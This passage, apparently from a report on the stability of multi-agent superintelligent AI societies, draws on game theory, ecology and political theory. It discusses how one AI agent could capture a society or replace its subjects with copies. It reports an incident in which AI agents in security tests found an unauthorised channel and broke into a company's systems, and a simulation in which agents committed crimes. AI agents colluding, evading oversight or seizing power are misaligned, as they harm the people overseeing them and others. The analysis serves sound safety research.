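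Selection can undermine a treaty even if no agent's goals change. If the treaty gives every agent one vote, the type that grows 1 percent faster will have a majority after 462 periods and can rewrite the terms without breaking the rules. If only the founders and their chosen heirs can vote, they keep control of the treaty, but they will have to enforce it on a population of agents who mostly want something else.

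## Would agents that adapt to one another settle down?

Agents with fixed goals may still keep changing what they do, because each one responds to the others. Game theorists often predict the result by looking for an equilibrium. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, as long as the players can choose their moves at random. But even when an equilibrium exists, the players may never reach it.

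### Round and round

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1. If A plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, B gains 0.25 a round on average by playing paper, so B plays more paper. That makes scissors better for A, which makes rock better for B, and so on. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) suggests that this cycle of adjustments may bring the players' overall frequencies closer to a third each. A long record of the game could therefore look like equilibrium even if neither player stopped adjusting.

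The same thing can happen wherever every option has a counter. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) gives the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot when viewers prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. Superintelligent agents choosing between methods of attack and defence could be in a similar position.

### Chaos with two players

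Sato and colleagues model two rock-paper-scissors players who learn from experience. Each player uses a move more often if it earns more than that player's average, and less often if it earns less. The adjustments are so small that the strategies change smoothly, and the players forget nothing. In a tie, one player gains a small amount and the other loses the same amount.

If a tie is worth nothing, the strategies circle the equilibrium regularly and never settle on it. If a tie is worth 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points still lead to regular motion, but others lead to chaos, in which tiny differences between starting strategies grow exponentially. The two kinds of starting point lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary one is.

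In the most chaotic case that Sato and colleagues list for a tie worth 0.25, an error in measuring the strategies doubles about every 14 units of the model's time. This would soon limit even a superintelligent agent's forecasts, because measuring the strategies a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 140 units, and the next 140 would take another thousandfold improvement.

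This kind of chaos isn't necessarily harmful. Both players earn the same on average as they would in equilibrium, though their results vary more from round to round. A society could be at peace even if its members' strategies never settled. The variation matters more if one bad round can destroy an agent.

The outcome also depends on how the agents learn. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* finds that players who gradually forget can fall into repeating cycles or a different kind of chaos. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) finds that occasional mistakes can remove the chaos and lead the players to equilibrium. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos can occur even when two players have only two moves each.

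### More players

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated two-player games at random and found that some learners settled down while others cycled or became chaotic. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extended this to larger groups in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. Their agents don't confer; after each round, every agent works out what each of its moves would have earned, then favours the moves with the best record, giving less weight to older rounds.

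Sanders and colleagues derived a formula for when play settles into a single stable pattern among agents with a very large number of moves and unrelated payoffs. The table shows the formula's results for agents that respond to past payoffs with a sensitivity of 0.01 on the model's scale. Memory here means the number of rounds it takes a result to lose about two thirds of its weight.

| Number of agents | Longest memory at which play settles |
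|---|---|
| 2 | about 61 rounds |
| 10 | about 20 rounds |
| 100 | about 6 rounds |

If the agents' interests tend to conflict and their memories are long, play usually becomes chaotic. If their interests tend to align, play settles, but into one of several patterns. As the number of agents with conflicting interests grows without limit, the range of conditions under which play settles shrinks to nothing. Sanders and colleagues could check the formula behind this result only in simulations of up to five agents, where it was roughly right.

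Superintelligent agents would presumably have excellent memories, which would make them less likely to settle in this model. Agents with short memories settle partly because they barely favour one move over another. But real payoffs aren't random, and a society might arrange them to align its members' interests. The result is better evidence that large groups of simple learners are hard to predict than that every large society is unstable.

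### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that no rule for adjusting strategies leads to equilibrium in every game if the rule involves no randomness, depends only on the players' current strategies and changes those strategies continuously. By their standard, a rule leads to equilibrium if the states to which players can keep returning, even with the help of arbitrarily small errors, are exactly the game's equilibria.

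The example game has two players with three moves each. Its equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all possible strategies has no holes. A successful rule would have to pull that whole set onto the loop, which is impossible for the same reason that nobody can pull a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it.

The theorem is narrower than it sounds. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that players can reach an equilibrium from any starting point in any game if they pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. This rule fails the stricter test in the example because players who start at another equilibrium on the loop would leave it for no reason. Games like the example are also extremely rare, and in almost all games some rule passes the full test.

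Milionis and colleagues also proved a version of their result for approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. That version covers a range of games, so it doesn't depend on a numerical coincidence. But it doesn't always apply to rules that involve randomness, and some of those rules almost certainly reach an approximate equilibrium.

The more serious obstacle is finding an equilibrium to move toward. Computer scientists know of no fast method that works in every game, and most doubt that one exists. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if no such method exists, no rule with steps that are all quick to compute can reach equilibrium in every game. They have proved this for the simple rule above, but not in general.

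### How peace wears away

A population that has reached an equilibrium may not stay there. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed that if players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma care enough about the future, no deterministic strategy can resist every mixture of newcomers.

Suppose a population plays the arms game from earlier, with each round worth nine tenths of the one before. Everyone uses tit-for-tat, which starts by holding back and then copies the opponent's last move. These agents each score 30 against each other, while an agent that always arms scores only 14 against them, so it can't spread. But a pacifist, which always holds back, also scores 30, so pacifists can spread by chance. Once they make up more than about 44 percent of the population, an agent that always arms does better than everyone else, because it scores 50 against each pacifist.

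García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). They explain that any strategy, however sophisticated, can be invaded this way if the game is likely to last long enough. Peace can return through an indirect invasion too. In a population that always arms, an agent that arms first and then copies its opponent does just as well as the others, so its numbers can also grow by chance. A newcomer that starts with two peaceful moves can then establish peace with these agents. In simulated populations of more than 500, indirect invasions caused over 80 percent of departures from equilibrium.

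*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found that finite populations cycled from always arming to tit-for-tat to pacifism and back. A population could spend almost all its time using tit-for-tat and still repeatedly return to always arming. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) notes that this model slightly lowers tit-for-tat's payoff, which gives pacifists an advantage over it. García and Traulsen also object that two of the model's three strategies are cooperative. When they included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, there was somewhat less cooperation.

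A society of superintelligent agents could therefore have a very good record of peace and still be at risk. If one collapse destroyed most of its members, the cycle would end.

### Which equilibrium?

Peace and permanent arming are both equilibria for patient agents, so the outcome can depend on where they start. Suppose agents value each round at six tenths of the one before, and every agent either plays tit-for-tat or always arms. If the more successful strategy spreads, tit-for-tat takes over when more than half the agents start with it, and arming takes over when fewer than half do.

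Suppose a new weapon raises the reward for arming against a peaceful opponent from 5 to 5.5. Tit-for-tat then spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already use it, so a society where 60 percent use it would slide into permanent arming. Banning the weapon later would restore peace only if more than half the population still used tit-for-tat.

Trivedi and colleagues warn that introducing a powerful AI system can tip a society from one equilibrium to another in this way. A new superintelligent agent joining an existing population could have the same effect.

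### Too many connections

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether large, complicated systems tend to be stable. May considered a system near equilibrium, in which each member would return to its resting state at a rate of 1 after a small disturbance if nothing else affected it. The members also influence one another at random, and each influence is as likely to amplify a change as to reduce it. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

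strength × √(number of members × connectedness) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. Strength is the typical size of an influence (its standard deviation), and connectedness is the fraction of possible influences that exist.

With a strength of 0.1 and a connectedness of 0.2, the limit is 500 agents. In a group of that size, about 100 others influence each agent. Because their pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the total is typically 0.1 × √100 = 1, which is just enough to overcome the agent's own tendency to return to rest. If every agent influenced every other, the limit would be only 100.

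Real networks can avoid this limit because their connections aren't random. A society can keep the number of partners per agent fixed as it grows, so its connectedness falls. A million agents with 50 partners each would be within the limit, because 0.1 × √50 is about 0.71. The arrangements we observe are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that have survived.

The type of relationship matters too. In 2012 the ecologists Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed that pairs like predators and prey make a system more stable, because more prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the number of prey. If every pair were like this, the limit in the example would rise from 500 to about 3,800. If the members of each pair either helped each other or harmed each other, the limit would fall to about 190. A network of trading partners and rivals could therefore be less stable than a random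 one.

May's condition also applies only to small disturbances around one equilibrium. A society that fails the condition will move away from that equilibrium, but it may settle at another without a war.

### Advantages that disappear with use

Suppose 1,000 agents run their computers at one of two hours each day, and electricity costs more at the busier hour. Today 600 use the first hour and 400 use the second. If 50 agents switch to the cheaper hour tomorrow, the difference between the two groups falls from 200 to 100. If 250 switch, the split becomes 350 to 650, and the difference rises to 300. If the agents keep responding this strongly, the swings will grow until almost everyone is switching back and forth between the two hours.

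Every agent in this example has correctly found the cheaper hour, but the pattern disappears because they all act on it. Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation "self-undermining" in this sense.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may fail to predict how the others will respond. A powerful new system creates situations that have never occurred before, so past data is a poor guide. The others may react to the prediction itself. The number of possible combinations of behaviour also quickly becomes too large to model.

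These are serious obstacles, but some predictions remain true after everyone reacts to them. If an agent announced that 500 agents would use each hour tomorrow, no agent would have a reason to make the prediction false. Agents that expect one another to react can look for predictions like this, which means looking for an equilibrium.

### The Flash Crash

In financial markets, machines have reacted to one another too fast for people to intervene. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the American regulators' report, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

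High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The seller's program responded to this volume by selling faster. The contracts lost more than 5 percent of their value in under five minutes, and the Dow Jones share index was at one point down almost 1,000 points on the day. Some shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

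An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within half an hour.

The crash could have happened even if no program had a faulty goal. Trivedi and colleagues cite it as an example of how automated buying and selling can produce instability. But trading resumed after the pause because an exchange had the power to impose one. Superintelligent agents without a common authority would have to build a similar mechanism themselves.

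### Could the agents reason their way to equilibrium?

Most of these models describe agents that adjust step by step without working out where their adjustments will lead. Two superintelligent agents playing rock-paper-scissors could instead calculate the equilibrium and play each move a third of the time from the start. This is a good reason to doubt that the simpler results about learning and chaos apply to such agents.

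But in that equilibrium every move earns the same, so an agent loses nothing by leaving it and gains if it can spot a pattern in its opponent's play. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic. Regular cycles wouldn't last, because the players could predict and exploit them.

Calculating an equilibrium is also much harder in complicated games. Galla and Farmer note that young children soon learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but that chess has about 10^47 possible positions and, when they wrote, no one had found perfect play despite a huge effort. A world with many superintelligent agents would be far more complicated than chess, and its members would have to model one another as well.

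The games these agents actually play may be easier to solve than the hardest ones. Some large classes of games can be solved quickly, including those where two players have exactly opposed interests. Agents that communicate can also aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium that relies on a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights, and is much easier to calculate. Simple learning rules can bring the long-run averages of play to a closely related kind of equilibrium, although day-to-day play may never settle.

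Reasoning could help against indirect invasions too. The results about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cover strategies that respond only to past moves. PrudentBot, which reads its opponent's code, defects against anyone who always cooperates, so such agents could not spread unnoticed among copies of it. Agents that can't read each other's code could stage small, harmless violations to check that their neighbours still retaliate.

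None of this determines which equilibrium the agents would choose, so they would still face the bargaining problems described earlier.

### Could they agree to slow down?

Slower or weaker reactions would prevent some of these problems. In the electricity example, the swings shrink if 50 agents switch instead of 250. In May's model, halving how strongly the agents influence one another raises the limit from 500 agents to 2,000. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash gave the market time to recover.

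An agent may gain by reacting slightly faster than the others. For example, the first to move its electricity use to different hours gets the cheapest power, and the first to sell in a falling market gets the best price. Agents would therefore be tempted to break an agreement to slow down, as countries are tempted to break an agreement not to arm, and the agents would need some way to enforce it.

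They could also remove the advantage of speed. If an exchange collects orders and matches them once a second, an agent that reacts in a thousandth of a second gains little over one that takes half a second. Matching in batches wouldn't work for attacks on a rival's data centres, because the attacker wouldn't wait. Slowing down also does little to stop pacifists from becoming more common during a long peace. If the agents made decisions half as often, the change would still happen, but it would take about twice as long.

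## What do theories of human society predict?

Human societies never settle into a fixed equilibrium, but some have kept order for centuries. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several mechanisms to explain how societies keep order and why they fall apart. Nearly all of these theories assume that people age and die, can't copy themselves and can only guess at one another's intentions. Superintelligent agents might differ in all these ways. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) raise the same difficulty for theories of justice, arguing that principles philosophers framed for humans won't apply unchanged to beings that can split into any number of duplicates and merge them again.

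### A power that everyone fears

*Leviathan* (Hobbes, 1651) argues that people with no common power over them are in a state of war. They are roughly equal in ability, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with help from others. They therefore have similar hopes of getting what they want, and they fight for gain, safety and reputation. Hobbes counts a lasting tendency to fight as war, even when no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

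Hobbes thought people could escape the state of nature by agreeing with one another to obey one person or assembly strong enough to make them keep their promises. He thought this power must be neither divided nor limited. In Bostrom's terms, he was recommending a singleton. *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains his reasons. If one body makes the laws and another enforces them, a disagreement between them can paralyse the government or start a civil war. If the sovereign's power has limits, someone must judge whether it has exceeded them, and whoever makes the final decision is the real sovereign.

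Hobbes's evidence was that people lock their doors even where there are laws and police, that peaceful countries can collapse into civil war, and that some peoples in America lived in violence without government. The last example now looks weak. As the economist Mancur Olson noted in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), anthropologists have found that small bands of hunter-gatherers usually keep order by voluntary agreement, often without a chief.

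Hobbes allowed subjects to resist when their lives were in danger, and held that their duty to obey ends when the sovereign stops protecting them. The best-known objection to his theory is that if each subject decides whether the protection is good enough, they may never have left the state of nature. Superintelligent agents could avoid this problem by running programs that made them obey the sovereign regardless of what they later thought, but they would then have no defence if the sovereign turned on them.

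Superintelligent agents might not need a sovereign to enforce their agreements. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", but agents that could read one another's programs might be able to trust a promise without enforcement. He also wrote that bees live together peacefully without a government because what is good for each bee is good for the hive. Copies of an agent that all serve one goal likewise have no conflict between individual and common interests.

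Hobbes also thought that anarchy was much easier for kings to bear than for ordinary people. Kings watch one another with forts and spies along their borders, but their subjects can still farm and trade. An agent with millions of copies resembles a kingdom more than a person, because some copies can stand guard while the rest work. Anarchy among such agents might look like a long cold war, which is wasteful and dangerous but doesn't stop all other activity.

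### Bandits who settle down

Olson doubted that large societies ever get order by agreement, and he knew of none that had established it through a contract among its members. In a population of a million, someone who helps keep the peace bears the full burden of that effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. This obstacle looks smaller for agents that can submit programs, since each could promise to do its share provided enough of the others did.

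Olson's own explanation of order came from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but defeated the roving bandit White Wolf, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes whatever he can find, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can get more by taking a regular share, because his victims then have a reason to work. He also gains from paying for order and other public goods. If he takes a third of all income, he profits from any such spending that raises total income by more than three times what he spent.

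An autocrat's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last ten years would collect only 50, so he does better to seize it, while one who expects to last forty years would collect 200 and so leaves it alone. Olson thought short reigns and disputed successions were the main reasons autocracies rarely prosper for more than a generation or two.

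Superintelligent agents seem to be ideal settled bandits only if they expect to stay in power. A ruler that didn't age would have no successor to worry about, but it would still have a short horizon if it expected a rival to overthrow it next year.

A more serious problem is that a superintelligent ruler could replace its subjects with copies of itself, which would hand over everything they produced. Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects his cattle, but a rancher does this because he needs them. If the ruler takes half of what its subjects make, a subject is worth keeping only if it produces more than twice as much as a copy would on the same computers. Some specialists might produce that much, but many agents probably would not.

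The main objection to the theory itself is that real dictators often don't behave like businessmen. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites Stalin and Mao, who ruled fixed territories and still did immense damage to them. A superintelligent ruler might fit the theory better while it was accumulating resources, since these are useful for almost any goal. Once it began spending them on its own goal, its subjects' output might no longer matter to it.

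Olson also argued that power-sharing can begin when no leader can defeat the others and their followers live too close together for each leader to rule a separate territory. Sharing power is then the best remaining option. He thought this happened in England after the revolution of 1689, when none of the victorious groups was strong enough to impose its will on the rest. They settled on a parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a bill of rights as insurance. Agents that ran in the same data centres and used the same power stations might also be too closely mixed to rule separate territories, while agents that had settled around different stars would be more likely to form separate autocracies.

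### Law without police

Groups can also enforce rules without a ruler. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models a legal order in which ordinary parties do all the punishing. Suppose a seller deals with two buyers and can gain 3 by cheating one of them. A boycott by one buyer would cost the seller 2, and a boycott by both would cost 4, so only a joint boycott deters cheating. But the buyer who wasn't cheated has lost nothing and may not agree that the seller did anything wrong.

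An institution with no force of its own can solve this problem by publicly announcing which acts count as wrongful. The second buyer then joins the boycott to show that it still supports the arrangement. If it stayed out, everyone would conclude that joint punishment had ended, and nobody would help if the seller later cheated it. Joining is worthwhile only if the second buyer expects the rules to protect it too, so they have to be general, stable, and open to complaints from everyone whose help is needed.

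Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland, the mining camps of the California Gold Rush and the courts of medieval merchants as apparent examples of law without central enforcement. Their model shows that such an order can exist, but not how one would form. Such an order also isn't guaranteed to be fair to everyone, because a group could coordinate on a standard that exploits members whose help it doesn't need. Iceland's system lasted for about three centuries, but it ended after a few families had gathered most of the chieftaincies, fought a civil war and accepted the rule of the Norwegian king.

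Superintelligent agents might find it easier than humans do to agree on which acts are lawful. They could publish a program that classifies any act as lawful or not, and every agent that ran it on the same evidence would get the same verdict. It is more doubtful that they could punish violators with a boycott, which hurts only those who need to trade. An agent that can replace its trading partners with copies of itself may not need to.

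The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a related kind of order, in which the users of a pasture, fishery or irrigation system govern it themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In the successful ones, it was clear who belonged, users helped to make the rules, and the people who checked for violations answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and members had easy ways to settle disputes. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred people from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, which was easy for neighbours to check.

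Michael Cox and colleagues' 2010 review of 91 later studies found good support for Ostrom's principles. Critics reply that most of the evidence comes from fairly small communities with stable membership, often in countries whose governments kept the wider peace.

Stable membership is the condition that superintelligent agents are most likely to break. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agents that can copy or replace themselves have less to fear from a bad reputation and are harder to hold to obligations and penalties. A farmer fined by the village of Törbel couldn't escape the penalty by taking on a new identity. Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate an agent responsible for what it does, but a superintelligent agent might have no operator. Other agents would then have to attach penalties to something it couldn't easily duplicate,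 such as its hardware or power supply. Inspection would help, because monitoring takes much of the effort in human commons, and agents that could read one another's records might do it with very little.

### Uniting against would-be rulers

Any of these arrangements could fail if one member became strong enough to ignore it. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that hunter-gatherers prevented this by acting together. When a man tried to dominate the group, the others mocked him, then disobeyed or shunned him, and in extreme cases killed him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the weak jointly dominate the strong.

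Foraging societies today tend to be more equal than farming ones. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) gives the Ju/'hoansi and the Hadza, two African peoples, as clear examples. But it describes challenges to the idea that equality was normal throughout human prehistory, including archaeological signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast. Evidence about the killings is especially thin. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham, who thinks that such executions made humans less aggressive, accepts that nobody can measure how common they were, according to *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*.

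Greater intelligence should help weaker agents form alliances against stronger ones. The model in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (2008) supports the idea that better memory, more awareness of conflicts and more skill at attracting allies let early humans form alliances that included the whole group. Apes also form alliances against dominant animals, but these are usually small and don't last.

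Large human groups struggle to stay egalitarian because people learn whom to trust by gossiping, which takes time away from finding food and sleeping. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017) puts the limit at about 150 people. In its model, larger populations split into rival coalitions, which can lead to war, migration or a return to hierarchy. A few larger societies, such as the Iroquois Confederation, nevertheless kept an egalitarian outlook. A group of 150 contains 11,175 pairs, which is a lot for people to follow through conversation but very few for a superintelligent agent. The limit for such agents could therefore be much higher.

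Two other features of human life may be harder to replace. A man who wants to rule has to sleep and can be killed with a single spear, but a superintelligent agent could survive an attack by keeping hidden copies. Human strength also varies within a narrow range. The strongest hunter in a band might be able to fight off two or three others, but he can't become strong enough to fight off fifty within a few months. Boehm's mechanism would work among superintelligent agents only if they acted before a would-be ruler became too powerful to stop. Even if it worked, it wouldn't necessarily bring peace with outsiders. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* points out that equality within hunter-gatherer groups existed alongside raids and endless cycles of revenge between them.

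### Could equals be captured?

A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that equal intelligence wouldn't protect a society from takeover by one of its members. In its example, artificial minds that are all equally brilliant, with no greed or malice, share a limited supply of computing power. One of them uses its share well, gets slightly ahead, and uses its lead to acquire more. Eventually it crowds out so many others that the society collapses. The collapse brings down the leader too, but the others suffer first. The leader can foresee this and still carry on, because it can shift the harm onto others or delay it beyond the time it cares about.

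The others could protect themselves with a rule that limits whichever agent becomes most powerful. But if they cap computing power, the leader can look for an advantage in better data or in influence over the people who write the rules. It can also stop the others from wanting a rule by persuading them that somebody else is to blame for their troubles or that they will soon become the leader themselves.

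That last step is the weakest. The essay assumes the other minds are as brilliant as the leader, and they outnumber it, so it is hard to see how the leader could fool them all. If extra computing power has made the leader cleverer, the minds are no longer equal, and the argument is about runaway leaders in general.

How quickly the lead grows therefore matters a lot. An agent that starts with a hundredth of the total and grows 2 percent a month faster than the rest needs about nineteen years to reach half, which gives equally clever neighbours plenty of time to notice. If it grows 50 percent a month faster, it needs less than a year.

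The claim about delayed harms is also doubtful for agents that don't age. A human ruler can leave the consequences to the next generation, but an agent that expects to be there when the society collapses has a reason to prevent the collapse if it cares about the distant future.

Olson gave a better reason for the others to fail, which is that each might leave the burden of stopping the leader to somebody else. Conditional programs could solve this, so capture seems most likely if an agent pulls ahead before the others can commit to such programs.

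### How order can vanish overnight

A society's order may also break down without any ruler or plan causing it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Suppose a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

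If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because nobody has a threshold of 1. Only one person riots instead of 100, although the two crowds are almost identical. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

This sensitivity also appears when the thresholds are less tidy. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about 6. Just above that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

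The 1978 paper contained no empirical test, and the people in its model follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets them make occasional mistakes, joining slightly too early or too late. These mistakes usually made crowds easier to predict. In crowds of 100 drawn at random near the critical point, about a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly. With an average error rate of about 3 percent, practically all of them did, because wherever a gap between thresholds stopped the riot, someone eventually joined by mistake. Crowds of 1,000 reached a full riot in less than half as many steps as crowds of 100.

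The same reasoning applies to a treaty among 100 superintelligent agents if each would abandon it after seeing a certain number of others do so. Macy and Evtushenko's result suggests that occasional errors could make such a treaty collapse even where a chance gap in the agents' thresholds would otherwise have prevented it.

Copying makes the outcome more extreme. If the 100 agents are copies that all have a threshold of 1, the treaty holds until one violates it by accident, and then all the others abandon it. If they all have a threshold of 50, the treaty can survive 49 accidental violations at once.

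Inspection could make a treaty more or less stable. Agents that could read one another's thresholds would know in advance that a treaty was going to unravel, and might all leave it on the same day. But they would also know exactly whose threshold to change to prevent this. In Granovetter's first crowd, paying one agent to raise its threshold from 1 to 2 would be enough to save the treaty.

His model also gives a reason not to judge agents by what they do in a group. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. About 700 then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few of them may have been ready to attack on their own, and the rest may have joined only once enough others had.

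### Pressure that builds slowly

Thresholds don't explain why so many people are close to rebelling. Peter Turchin, building on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, traces this to three slow trends. Ordinary people become poorer as the supply of labour outgrows demand. The number of people who want positions of power outgrows the number of positions, and some of these surplus elites start to lead the discontented. The state runs short of money and loses its ability to respond. Turchin multiplies measures of the three trends to estimate the pressure towards rebellion, so if all three double, the pressure rises eightfold.

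Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov traced such cycles, typically two or three centuries long, in the history of Rome, England, France and Russia. In 2010 Turchin forecast that political instability in the United States would rise over the following decade, and it did. Many historians object that records from the distant past are too sparse for such measurements, and that a category like "elite" is loose enough to fit many stories. One successful forecast about one country could also be luck.

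The theory is about states, so it applies most directly to any joint institutions the agents set up. Suppose 100 agents sit on a council that governs the rest. If the members were humans who each served for 30 years, three or four seats would open every year. Agents that don't age might never leave, so ambitious newcomers would have to wait for the council to expand or remove a member. Copying could add newcomers within hours, and could also push ordinary incomes towards subsistence, as in Hanson's example of the lawyer. Pressures that take two centuries to build up among humans might then build up very quickly. But agents would also have some remedies that humans lack. For example, rivals for a seat could merge into a single member.

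In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, laws and specialists. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less, and maintaining them all takes more and more resources. Eventually the society has no reserves left to deal with a shock, and many of its members would be better off without it. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in loot, but defending the empire later cost so much that emperors reduced the silver in their coins until there was hardly any left.

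This theory can easily explain a collapse afterwards but is hard to use to predict one, because nobody has a good way to measure a whole society's complexity or what the society gets in return for it. The eastern half of the Roman Empire also faced heavy costs but lasted another thousand years, which Tainter later attributed partly to its success in simplifying its government and army.

A society of superintelligent agents could also take disproportionately more work to maintain as it grows. If every agent has to inspect every other, 20 agents need 190 inspection arrangements and 200 agents need 19,900, about a hundred times as many. But agents that could redesign all their institutions at once might simplify them more easily than humans do.

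Tainter also thought that a state surrounded by rivals of similar strength can't simply collapse, because one of them would take it over. In a multipolar world, an agent that had become too complicated to maintain itself would therefore probably lose its resources to a rival. That would change the division of power without ending the society, unless many agents declined at the same time.

### Do rivals usually find a way to live together?

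Some writers are more optimistic because rival powers often reach arrangements that both can tolerate. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys make it easier to catch rodents. Criminal gangs divide up territory more often than they wipe one another out. These writers argue that greater capability shouldn't change this pattern, because a more capable agent can destroy a rival more easily but can also avoid it or cooperate with it more easily.

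Sceptics reply that groups of rivals that destroyed themselves quickly are no longer there to observe, so most of the groups we see are those that found some balance. If 90 out of every 100 such groups fell apart within ten years and the other ten lasted for centuries, an observer on an ordinary day would see mostly stable groups. Real examples of failure include Lake Victoria, where hundreds of fish species have disappeared, and Guam, which has lost most of its forest birds. Most new companies also fail.

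This reply weakens the optimists' evidence, but it doesn't show that groups of rivals usually fail. Finding that out would require choosing a set of rivals at the start and following all of them, including those that disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal did this for countries in *State Death* (2007). The system of independent states has survived, but about half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist.

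People, gangs and countries all depend on others for things they can't do well themselves, which gives them a reason to tolerate their rivals. An agent that could copy itself and learn any skill would depend on others much less, and no historical sample can correct for this difference. The claim that capability makes destruction and cooperation easier by the same amount is therefore doubtful, because capability may also reduce the gains from cooperating.

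Fazal finds that countries have very rarely disappeared through conquest since 1945. She attributes much of this to a norm against conquest that powerful states, above all the United States, have supported. Weak countries thus became safer without becoming strong. Superintelligent agents could adopt a similar norm, but it would be most fragile when the agents strong enough to enforce it also had the most to gain from breaking it.

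## What have experiments with societies of current AI agents found?

There are no historical examples of agents that can copy themselves, but researchers can observe groups of current AI agents. This report has already described some experiments that test one specific question, such as whether language models can share a lake or read each other's programs. Others follow a whole group to see whether it survives, or whether it does better than a single agent would.

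### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World*, a simulation by Emergence AI, a startup that builds AI for businesses, comes closest to a complete society. It put ten agents in each of five towns for 15 days. The agents had jobs, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and could talk, keep diaries, and vote on proposals, which needed 70 percent approval. Their energy ran down over time, and they died if they didn't earn more. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents could still punch someone or start a fire. The towns differed only in which language model ran the agents.

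| Model | Recorded crimes | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Still active at the end, with crime still rising |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town ended after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within seven days |
| A mixture | 352 | Seven of the ten died |

Emergence AI ran each set-up "several times" and gives figures from one run that it considers representative. It reports that the numbers varied between runs but each town's general pattern stayed the same. It doesn't explain what it counted as a crime, so telling a lie and setting a fire might each count as one crime.

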